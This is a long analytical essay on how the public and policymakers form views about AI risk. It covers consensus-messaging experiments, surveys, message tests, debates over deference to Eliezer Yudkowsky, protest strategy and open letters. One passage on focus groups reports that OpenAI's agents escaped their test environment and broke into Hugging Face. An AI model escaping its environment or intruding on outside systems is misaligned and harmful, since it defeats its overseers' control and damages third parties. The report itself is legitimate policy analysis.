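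The main criticism came from Dan Kahan's *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), which pointed out that the team had compared the message groups with the control group only on their estimates of scientific agreement. For the remaining links, the team had pooled everyone's answers. The pooled answers showed that people who raised their estimate of scientific agreement also tended to become more supportive, but not that the message had caused it. When Kahan compared the groups directly, their support for action differed by 2.5 points and their belief that climate change is happening by 1.3, and neither difference was statistically significant. Belief had risen by the same amount among the people who read about *Star Wars*.

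Kahan seems right that the 2015 data do not establish the second step, but they don't rule it out. The control group had only about 100 people, if the 11 groups were of similar size, and the margin of error on support was roughly 4.5 points either way, so an effect of half a point would have been too small to detect. Van der Linden's team replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the messages influenced key beliefs directly and support indirectly, and backed this up with a larger replication.

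The best available evidence is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and methods in advance. The 10,527 participants were not representative of their countries, and two-thirds had degrees. The table shows the effect of the 97 per cent message compared with a control message. The last column expresses this effect as the percentile where the average reader of the message would rank among people who had not read it, with the 50th meaning no change.

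| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68th |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52nd to 54th |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | No direct effect | 50th |

The message worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less or leaned right, which counts against the fear that such messages work only on people who already agree.

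Participants might just be repeating the number they were shown. In the 2015 experiment, nearly a third of those who read a consensus message answered exactly 97 afterwards. But *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that people who give this answer also change their own beliefs slightly more than people who give a different one, whereas mere repetition would produce the opposite. It is less clear that the changes last. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which Americans became more confident that humans cause climate change, but the increase had disappeared six months later. Their support for climate policies did not rise even at first.

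The message has less effect at each step, and the least effect on support for policy, so an aide who persuades voters that researchers are worried about AI should not assume that she has won votes for a ban.

### Consensus messages about AI

Experimenters have begun to apply the gateway model to AI, but to build support for it rather than concern about its risks. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, February 2026) describes two preregistered experiments on messages that scientists agree about beneficial uses of AI. The messages led people to think that scientists agree more, which made them more hopeful and more favourable towards AI. These changes in turn made them more supportive of AI research and more willing to tell others about it.

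The messages worked more through beliefs about AI among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, and more through hope among people who didn't doubt it.

These effects on support are indirect, like the ones Kahan criticised, and they concern enthusiasm rather than fear. They are not good evidence that the public will follow researchers who warn of a catastrophe, but they suggest that an industry group could use claims of scientific agreement as effectively as a safety campaign could.

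A safety campaign would also struggle to write an honest message of this kind, because there is no AI equivalent of the 97 per cent consensus among climate scientists. At most, it could truthfully say that four or five in ten of the AI researchers in Katja Grace's survey gave disaster at least a 10 per cent chance. Voters might find that alarming, or might conclude that the experts can't agree. The climate experiments give little guidance here, because they tested messages about near-unanimity. According to one report's headline, *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*, so the speakers would also start with less public trust.

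### The Harvard event

The study closest to a researcher warning the public in person is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put objections to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. As a co-author of the study, Soares was helping to measure his own persuasiveness.

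About 180 people came, and the organisers could match both surveys for 89 of them. These respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went on largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The median answer moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. The average, using the midpoint of each range, rose from about 51 to 57 per cent.

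| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | -4 |

The most striking percentages come from very few people. Nine newcomers raised their estimates and two experts lowered theirs. Kestin and Soares call the experts' shift tentative, and it could easily be due to chance.

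The study had no control group, so we cannot tell how much of the change the event caused. Some people might have given a higher answer the second time because they had spent an hour thinking about extinction, or because they wanted to please the speaker. The *Star Wars* readers show that this is possible, since their belief in climate change rose without any message about it. The organisers could have partly addressed this by sending a random half of the ticket-holders to an equally long talk on another subject and giving them the same two surveys.

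The difference between newcomers and experts is harder to dismiss, because people at every level answered the same question twice. But newcomers may be quicker to agree with a speaker. The organisers also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who were surprised by the talk might have decided that they had known little beforehand.

Even if the event did cause the shift, it is unclear whether the newcomers reasoned well. People who have never heard an argument should react to it more than people who have already taken it into account, so a sensible audience would produce roughly the results in this table, but so would an impressionable one. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, after an hour with one well-prepared advocate. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to repeat the event with an equally skilled sceptic.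 If newcomers then lowered their estimates by 12 points and became just as confident, it would be hard to say that they had learned much about AI.

The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in earlier polls.

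### Headlines, slogans and a real incident

Most voters will see these warnings as headlines. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31, which was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

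The experiments mainly tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as bias and misinformation. The results showed no consistent sign of this. In one experiment the existential headlines seemed to make people think that present harms mattered less, but the result did not reappear in the next. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

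According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive between 2026 and 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs, but hardly changed when they expected job losses or whether they wanted the government to retrain workers or pay everyone a basic income.

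Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared the warnings with one another. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

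This method can only rank messages. A theme that comes last may still persuade people, and without a group that saw no messages, nobody can tell whether the jobs messages would have produced any extra signatures. Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about extinction, and a single badly received message, about an AI therapist, pulled down the whole mental health theme. Still, Trippenbach and colleagues work on AI risk and say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

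They conclude that campaigners should start from everyday harms and direct the resulting pressure towards general rules, such as testing before release and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that the pressure might produce only age limits on chatbots. Voters' support gained this way may also not reflect what researchers know. A father who backs a ban on superintelligence because he is worried about his daughter's chatbot is not relying on safety researchers, and an age limit might satisfy him completely.

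The test took place before the events of 2026, which may have made existential risk less abstract. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, in late July and in August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The first script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

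Between the rounds, full details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For the next round, the researchers replaced the three executives with an account of the break-in. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

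The first script gave people a second-order reason, that well-placed people are worried, and the second gave them a first-order one. The result is therefore encouraging for anyone who wants voters to consider evidence rather than defer to prominent people. But participants could not check the account of the break-in, so they had to trust whoever wrote the script. The comparison is also loose, because Engagious reports no figures for the size of the effect and the scripts differed in other ways. For example, the second openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The executives also sell the product they were warning about, so conservatives who dismissed Altman might have listened to an independent researcher.

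Participants in the first round supported six specific measures, including government testing of AI systems and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. This result doesn't fit the gateway model. The measures resemble the cheap policies that even a sceptic should accept under the previous section's cost calculation. Campaigners for such measures may not need to convince voters that AI could kill everyone, though campaigners for a permanent ban probably do.

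### Does it matter who is speaking?

Two experiments kept a message the same and changed its stated source. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had an AI model write arguments for four policies on which few Americans have firm opinions, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They showed each of 1,601 people one argument. They told a random third of the participants that a human policy expert had written it, another third that an expert AI model had, and the rest nothing about the author.

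Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose about one point more when the label named a human expert than when it named an AI, and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Neither gap was significant. About nine in ten people believed the labels, so disbelief does not explain the small gaps. But older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

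The 9.74 points are a before-and-after change with no control group, like the Harvard figures, but the comparison between labels is sound because the labels were assigned at random. The result of that comparison has two possible explanations. Readers may have judged the arguments on their merits, in which case the author's name should not matter much. Or they may have ignored where the arguments came from, in which case a dishonest author would have persuaded them just as well. The second explanation would be worrying for AI risk, where most voters can't judge the arguments.

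The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because every named author was presented as an expert. Gallegos and colleagues also told the model to cite expert endorsements in its arguments, so even readers who saw no label were told that experts agreed.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, got a similar result with a message about AI itself. They divided 2,142 Americans into a control group that read nothing and four groups that read about AI's effects on the environment. The news was either good or bad, and came from a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from -100 to 100, bad news made people's view of AI's environmental impact 28 points more negative when it came from the scientist and 30 when it came from the journalist. Good news made it about 20 points more positive from either. The messenger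 affected only one of the outcomes they measured, people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge.

The journalist in this experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so readers who treated the journalist and the scientists alike may have been reasonable. As with climate change, views about policy moved much less than beliefs. The bad news shifted beliefs by 29 points on average but raised support for regulating AI companies by only about 5 points, on a scale of the same length.

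Endorsements may matter more when they come from several kinds of people. Sustainability Online's *US consumers more likely to support environmental issues when backed by scientists* reports a study in which Americans who saw that both scientists and ordinary citizens endorsed environmental solutions remained willing to act on them, for example by donating money, even when powerful institutions were opposed. Because this effect was found for the two endorsements together, it does not show that an endorsement from scientists alone would be enough.

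None of these experiments tested whether people follow the more reliable source, though such a test would not be hard to run. Experimenters could show all readers the same prediction about AI, telling some that it came from a researcher whose last five predictions came true and others that it came from one whose last five failed. They could also tell some readers that five researchers had reached a conclusion separately, and others that four of the five were repeating the first. If readers changed their views by the same amount whichever version they saw, campaigners could still persuade them, but the aide would have little reason to treat public opinion as a sign of which researchers are right.

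### Researchers who recommend policies

Researchers who want to warn the public may hesitate to also endorse a law for fear of losing credibility. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether advocacy has this effect. Each of 1,235 Americans read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. The mildest post only reported a finding, while others called for action in general or for a particular policy. Participants rated the scientist about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly across the six versions.

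How much credibility a scientist loses seems to depend on what the scientist asks for. Readers may have expected someone worried about the climate to support carbon limits, and been unpleasantly surprised by a call for nuclear power. If so, an AI researcher could probably recommend safety testing without losing much credibility, but recommending 20-year prison sentences might damage it, as recommending nuclear plants did.

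Taking sides in an election seems to be riskier. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Floyd Zhang (2023) randomly assigned more than 4,000 Americans to read about either the endorsement or an unrelated announcement from the journal. Donald Trump's supporters who read about the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, and asked for its articles on COVID vaccines less often when offered them. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. Biden's supporters hardly changed, and there was little sign that the endorsement altered anyone's opinion of either candidate.

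Readers can reasonably treat an endorsement as a sign of political bias and be more careful with the journal's editorials. But the endorsement is much weaker evidence about whether the vaccine trials published in the journal were sound. These readers turned away from a good source on a medical question because they disliked its politics. A study that measured only persuasion would have missed this failure to defer.

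Neither experiment was about AI, but people probably form opinions of researchers from their claims, as well as judging the claims by their opinion of the researchers. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), an experiment with 2,545 Americans, starts from the idea that people learn something about scientists even from a plain statement of scientific agreement.

Supporting the Sanders–Casar bill falls somewhere between supporting carbon limits and endorsing a presidential candidate, because the bill proposes a specific law but both its sponsors caucus with the Democrats. If a researcher describes a worrying test result and praises the bill in the same interview, some Republicans may discount the result. When the aide arranges a hearing, she could ask one witness to explain what the models did and another to argue for the ban.

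## Deference and political advocacy inside the AI safety community

Members of the AI safety community have argued in public about whom they relied on and how doing so harmed them. Their arguments provide some evidence of what happens when people who trust the same few thinkers work together for years, which experiments on how strangers react to a message can't measure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for more than 20 years, and helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. A community of researchers, donors and writers grew around his essays. Much of that community is connected to effective altruism, and many of its arguments take place on the online forum LessWrong.

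Accounts by members of the AI safety community are better evidence about their own choices than about the community as a whole. If someone says that he chose his research topic because Yudkowsky was working on it, he is probably right, especially as the admission is a little embarrassing. His account is weaker evidence of why hundreds of other people made similar choices, and he cannot know what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The community is also unusual in its beliefs. A commenter on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* grants that people in the community may have thought more than others about whether AI could cause extinction, but says that their motives for doing so make them a biased sample.

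### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI with the wrong goals was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that newcomers were accepting this on trust. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (2022), he argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk any more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from such AI this century in the low to mid single digits, in percentage terms.

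His argument relies on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions, of which these are the clearest:

| Year | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, arrives by 2010 and causes extinction by default | It did not arrive |
| 2001 | Yudkowsky's small team builds an AI that surpasses humans, probably by about 2010 | The team never built one |
| 2008 | A small team with little computing power makes a breakthrough, and its AI soon transforms the world | Progress so far has taken huge amounts of computing power and data |

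Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" and says a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the 1999 prediction, and he has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. One reader compared quoting it to digging up somebody's bad high school essay. Garfinkel answered that students don't usually found an organisation and spend years trying to prevent an extinction they have predicted. He also thought the old prediction was relevant because it was so similar to the new one.

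Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but rejected Garfinkel's conclusion. Ngo argued that anyone who says something new about a hard subject will get some of it wrong, and that most people with error-free track records have never made a big claim. He thinks non-specialists should defer to others mainly on which ideas to take seriously, and says Yudkowsky has done extremely well on that question, since the effective altruism community has moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's views.

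That last piece of evidence is weak if people changed their views because they trusted him, as Garfinkel suspected. Garfinkel also replied that having an idea first does not make someone the best judge of whether it is true. For example, the first person to take the COVID lab-leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best person to ask whether it is correct. Someone who was early may be attached to the theory, or may have been early only because they tend to draw conclusions before the evidence supports them.

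Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, added that exact probabilities matter to people who have to make decisions now. He gave the example of a donor who could pay for work to prevent extinction by a pandemic. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone (a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky), that work matters only in the one future in 10,000 where people survive AI, so it has one ten-thousandth of the value it would have if AI posed no risk. If the risk from AI is below 50 per cent, the work keeps more than half its value.

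Ngo proposed a different way to defer, in which a donor could give each adviser a weight and divide the money accordingly between the projects they recommend, instead of adopting anyone's probability. Shah thought this reasonable, but pointed out that cutting one adviser's weight from 50 to 30 per cent would still move a fifth of the money.

A vote in Congress cannot be divided. For such choices, Ngo suggested concentrating the weight given to each adviser's outlook on the decisions that matter most under that outlook. Suppose the aide gives a weight of 20 to an adviser who shares Yudkowsky's fears and 80 to one with more ordinary concerns, and her boss faces ten votes. The second adviser cares equally about all ten and puts 8 on each. The first puts all 20 on the AI bill and decides that vote. Any weight above about 9 out of 100 would be enough. This could be fair, since the second adviser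 decides the other nine votes, but it lets whoever is most alarmed about AI decide the AI vote.

The aide may not need to settle whose record is better. In the earlier calculation, which used made-up numbers, a well-enforced halt was worth adopting if the chance of a catastrophe was above 2 per cent. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is above that threshold even when halved, and so is 4 per cent, which is within Garfinkel's range. The threshold for a badly enforced halt was 50 per cent, so there she would have to decide how far to discount Yudkowsky's estimate.

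Garfinkel later conceded that he had not shown how to weigh Yudkowsky's failed predictions against his long experience, and that the post's main claim was therefore "under-supported". He stood by the narrower claim that the record suggests a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. That seems right, and the aide has another reason for caution. The June 2026 LessWrong post *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* puts Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares on one side of the argument about rogue superintelligence, and almost everyone who works on or studies large language models on the other. Some of the latter are very worried too, but if the aide adopts Yudkowsky's near-certainty, she rejects the view of most of the people she might have asked.

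### A strategy that people copied

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, thinks deference damaged the community's strategy as well as its risk estimates. In *The problem of graceful deference*, posted on LessWrong in November 2025, he recalls working in 2016 on decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent would choose. When people asked him why, he explained how it would help researchers understand and control future AI. He now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics.

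He believes that many others did something similar and so all made the same mistake at the same time, putting too much effort into technical research and too little into what he calls "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence. Because each of them gave technical reasons and left out Yudkowsky's influence, their reliance on his judgement looked like independent agreement.

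Benson-Tilsen's admission is good evidence about one researcher, but there are other explanations for what the rest did. Mathematicians and programmers might have preferred technical work whoever was leading them. Some people also deliberately avoided publicity. Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people) reports that the field feared public warnings would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's bestseller about the danger was part of the reason OpenAI's founders set up the company. It is also unclear whether many people would have listened to a campaign against superintelligence in 2016, six years before ChatGPT.

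Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objected that people need not have deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy at all. Dai listed mistakes by Yudkowsky that he says were obvious at the time and that he had argued against. For example, Yudkowsky thought that a small team could win the race to build advanced AI while also making it safe, and worried too little that trying would inspire others to join the race. Dai also faulted him for writing so confidently that readers trusted him too much. In Dai's view, someone about to spend a career on AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first.

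Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take a whole career, and that he had been "just a kid" when he started. He had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. But people, donors and whole fields will go on deferring to some extent, so he wanted to know how they could do it with less damage. He still considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, which to him makes the example more worrying, because deference did harm even though people had picked the right person.

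Dai suspected that they had not. He suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to the problem but less good at choosing a direction, and that people who admired his explanations also trusted his choices. Non-specialists can make the same mistake if they trust a researcher's advice about laws because the research is brilliant.

Dai seems to be right about full-time researchers. If his criticisms were online and the mistakes were as obvious as he says, people choosing a career could have read what he wrote. The aide doesn't have years to study AI strategy, but she can spend an afternoon reading the best critic of whoever she relies on most.

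Benson-Tilsen had written a longer list of problems in 2022, in *Dangers of deference*. Apart from information cascades, these are the most relevant to the aide:

- A borrowed opinion comes without the details that produced it, so the borrower can't tell how new evidence should change it. An aide who believes "15 per cent" only because a researcher said so will not know whether a successful safety test should lower it to 14 or to 5.
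- People who plan to defer anyway have less reason to look for information.
- They may copy beliefs that the other person doesn't hold. If a researcher stays at an AI company to influence it from inside, admirers may conclude that the researcher thinks the company is safe.
- Money and power that follow reputation attract hype and fraud, especially when people defer to whoever already has the most followers.

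One commenter replied that relying on others also saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, as long as they rely on mainstream thinkers, not contrarians. Another suggested deferring to others about what is worth investigating rather than about what is true. That would suit the aide. If a new test result alarms a researcher she respects, she can put it at the top of her reading list before she changes her estimate.

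### Remedies

In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, written shortly after he posed the problem, Benson-Tilsen suggests ways for people to defer openly and does not ask them to stop. The simplest is to say something like "I haven't studied this, and I'm going by what she says." He ranks this between doing original work and showing it to others, which he considers most respectable, and deferring while pretending not to, which he considers least. He asks listeners to accept it as a decent answer, because otherwise people feel they have to invent reasons, and if someone refutes one, they will produce another without changing their minds.

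The next remedy is to name the source, so that listeners don't count one person's opinion several times. They can then check whether that person said it, and critics can respond directly to whoever made the argument.

People can also say what would make them stop trusting a researcher. The aide may be unable to name an experiment that would change her mind about AI, but she can still write, "I will stop relying on this researcher if most of her predictions for next year fail, or if she keeps repeating a claim after someone has refuted it." She could check both conditions without a doctorate.

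The last of these remedies is to argue from premises that one can defend without relying on experts. Benson-Tilsen's example is the embryos that fertility clinics discard. He doesn't know when a developing child gains a soul, and would have to ask specialists about a four-month-old fetus. But he is sure that a seven-day-old embryo has no soul, which is enough for him to defend the clinics. Many religious people are equally sure that he is wrong, so others may still reject a premise that someone can defend without experts.

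A campaigner against superintelligence could use the same method. Suppose she is a retired nurse who cannot judge alignment research, the technical work on making AI systems do what people intend. She could sort her claims like this:

| Claim | Can she defend it herself? |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone | No, she would be relying on a few researchers |
| People who build advanced AI disagree about whether it can be made safe | Yes, by quoting what they have said in public |
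| A company should not expose the public to a serious danger until it has shown that the risk is acceptable | Yes, this is a moral claim |
| Passing a particular test shows that a model is safe enough | No, she would need engineers |

Her argument doesn't need the first claim. She could say that the maker of a new drug has to provide evidence that the drug is safe before hospitals give it to patients, even if nobody has proved it harmful. An AI company that says its models are safe should have to do the same. To answer her, the company would have to show either that its evidence is good or that the danger is too small to need any, and she would not have to win a debate about how a neural network forms its goals.

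She still has to defer to researchers to some extent. Developers of ordinary software don't have to prove that it won't end civilisation, so she needs some reason to treat AI differently, and she will get part of that reason from researchers. But she only has to trust them that the danger is serious, and far more of them believe that than believe disaster is nearly certain.

Her argument also leaves open how much proof is enough. No technology is perfectly safe, and a standard that no company could meet would amount to a ban. She would need specialists to propose a standard, and could then ask whether the public should accept the risk it allows. Her argument supports the part of the Sanders–Casar bill that makes companies wait for safety rules and a review, but not the permanent ban on superintelligence, because the ban would apply even to a company that could supply the proof.

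Some people in the community would go further than Benson-Tilsen and have everyone speak from their independent impression. They think the group would learn faster, even if each speaker were wrong more often. Relatedly, Ngo argues that researchers who say what they personally think will seem rasher than colleagues who have moved towards everyone else's view, so people who judge by track records may trust the researchers who contribute least.

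This makes sense among researchers, but when the aide's boss asks how likely a catastrophe is, he needs her all-things-considered view. In Benson-Tilsen's version, she would give both figures and explain the difference, which takes one extra sentence. She can also ask researchers which kind of figure they are giving her before she compares their records.

### Slogans and precision

Campaigners rarely have room for that extra sentence. *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, which jacobjacob published in October 2023, is a conversation between two people who disagreed about how much this matters. Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, organises protests for a pause in AI development. Miles makes YouTube videos about AI safety.

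At one of the protests, Miles had carried a sign that said only "Careful Now", because he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse in so few words. He thought almost any policy had at least a 20 per cent chance of making things worse, so shouting for one felt almost dishonest. Elmore replied that a less specific slogan can be just as true. In Elmore's view, people who see "Pause AI" learn that AI is dangerous and that stopping is an option, and they don't mistake the slogan for a draft law.

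But people who support the same short slogan can disagree about policy. When someone in the conversation objected that "Pause AI" might also delay harmless systems that save lives, Elmore said she did mean to pause both development and deployment. Representative Casar says his bill would not pause all AI systems. A voter could carry Elmore's sign and support either position, so the aide can't tell from the size of a crowd which position the people in it support.

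More precise wording does not always help. For a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office, Elmore chose a message she thought was simple, that the company should not release its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Some people found it too technical. Others suggested on Twitter that it was racist because it seemed to imply that foreign companies could not build equally powerful models.

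Miles was more worried about what campaigning does to the campaigner. Someone who wants to win an argument may choose a phrase because it persuades people, forget that this was the reason, and end up believing it. People can also tie their identity to a position so closely that changing their minds becomes painful. He compared careful thinking to making computer chips in a dust-free room, and politics to mud wrestling, and doubted that anyone could do both at once.

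Elmore thought people could switch between the two. Critics had warned her that protesting might corrupt her because it was too much fun, but so far she had found it hard and thankless. She and Miles were both generalising mainly from their own experience, and people may not notice when their own judgement has slipped. Before starting, a campaigner worried about this could write down her estimate of the risk and what would lower it, then ask a friend who disagrees with her to review it a year later.

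Elmore also mentioned a fellow organiser who was more confident in campaigning for a pause than in the pause itself. His position is coherent because the campaign might win a milder, better law. But a legislator who sees him at a rally will assume that he believes in a pause. If the aide meets him, she should ask what he would do if he could write the law himself.

Caution can distort judgement too. Elmore says that years earlier she had known enough to question the community's neglect of politics, but assumed she was missing something because she knew little about machine learning: "I think I just deferred too much." Her account supports Benson-Tilsen's, and her mistake was particularly avoidable because she was deferring to technical people about politics. By the end of the conversation, Miles had come to suspect that the community's reluctance to consider advocacy was irrational, though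 he still did not want to do it himself.

### Do non-specialists strengthen the movement?

A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. Alex McCoy, of the political group Humans First, thinks the AI safety community needs allies with far more voters behind them. He says Congress will pass some law about AI regardless, and the groups that take part will shape it. He would bring in people worried about jobs, surveillance, their children or nearby data centres.

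Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that such a coalition would eventually drop the issue of extinction, which safety researchers most want it to address. Measures that attract large crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. Leicht thinks the community's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy mass movement could lose both.

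Polls partly support Leicht, since the public ranks extinction low among its worries about AI. McCoy could reply that safety researchers have not won the laws they want on their own. A parent and a safety researcher could both support independent testing before release without either deferring to the other. A coalition for a ban on superintelligence would be harder to build, since many of these allies would accept weaker rules.

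Careless language is a bigger problem for a large movement than for a small one. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired John Sherman to lead its public engagement. It parted with him about two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down.

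In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI. PauseAI, a protest group whose chat server he had used, condemned the attack. Four years earlier Garfinkel had warned that someone convinced of imminent doom might do something drastic and harmful. *Transformer*'s article suggests that organised politics gives frightened people a better outlet, and points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect. We cannot tell from a single attack whether campaigning makes violence more or less likely, but the attack is a good reason for campaigners not to claim more certainty than they have.

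Yudkowsky has changed course as well. He and Soares now spend much of their effort persuading the public, and in February 2026 they met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, seven months before Sanders unveiled his bill. On Benson-Tilsen's account, this change corrects an old mistake. But people who take up campaigning mainly because Yudkowsky has would be repeating the same kind of mistake, even if campaigning turns out to be the better strategy. If a campaigner tells the aide that the AI safety community now supports a ban, she should ask how many of its members reached that view independently.

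## Open letters and California's AI bills

A campaigner who wants to show the aide that researchers support a ban will probably hand her a list of signatures. Three short public statements have been especially prominent since 2023. Some people signed more than one, but the demands differ, so she has to ask for each statement whether the signatories know enough to judge what they signed.

| Statement | Demand | What AI researchers can judge | What they have no special training to judge |
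|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Stop training the most powerful models for six months | Whether developers understand and control their models | Whether companies and governments would comply |
| May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | How AI might cause a catastrophe | How the danger compares with pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Whether anyone knows how to control it | How to write and enforce the law, and what it would cost |

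### A six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included all key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on the market.

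Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page shows 31,810 signatures. The Sentience Institute has described the signatories as more than 33,700 "experts", but the institute that hosts the letter invites any reader to sign, so the aide can't tell from the total how many are AI researchers. Not everyone who signed expected a pause. Musk said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to one and had wanted to put his view on record, according to Fortune (2023).

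Researchers who rejected the letter had very different reasons. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google to warn about AI, which he considered an existential risk, but another Fortune (2023) article reported that he called a pause "utterly unrealistic". In IT World Canada's *The world according to Hinton*, he says there is too much money to be made from going fast, and that the main task is to work out how to make AI benevolent.

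Yann LeCun thought the fears themselves were unrealistic, as did Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who has taught millions of people through online courses. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) adds that only governments could make a pause work, and that having them intervene would do even more harm to competition and innovation. He also argues that a six-month pause would make little difference over decades.

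The letter's list of supporting research begins with a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. Its authors objected to the letter in Gebru, Bender and colleagues' *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They liked a few of the institute's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated media, but thought the letter ignored harms already happening, including the exploitation of workers. They agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions, and thought the same of academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Eliezer Yudkowsky complained instead that the letter understated the problem.

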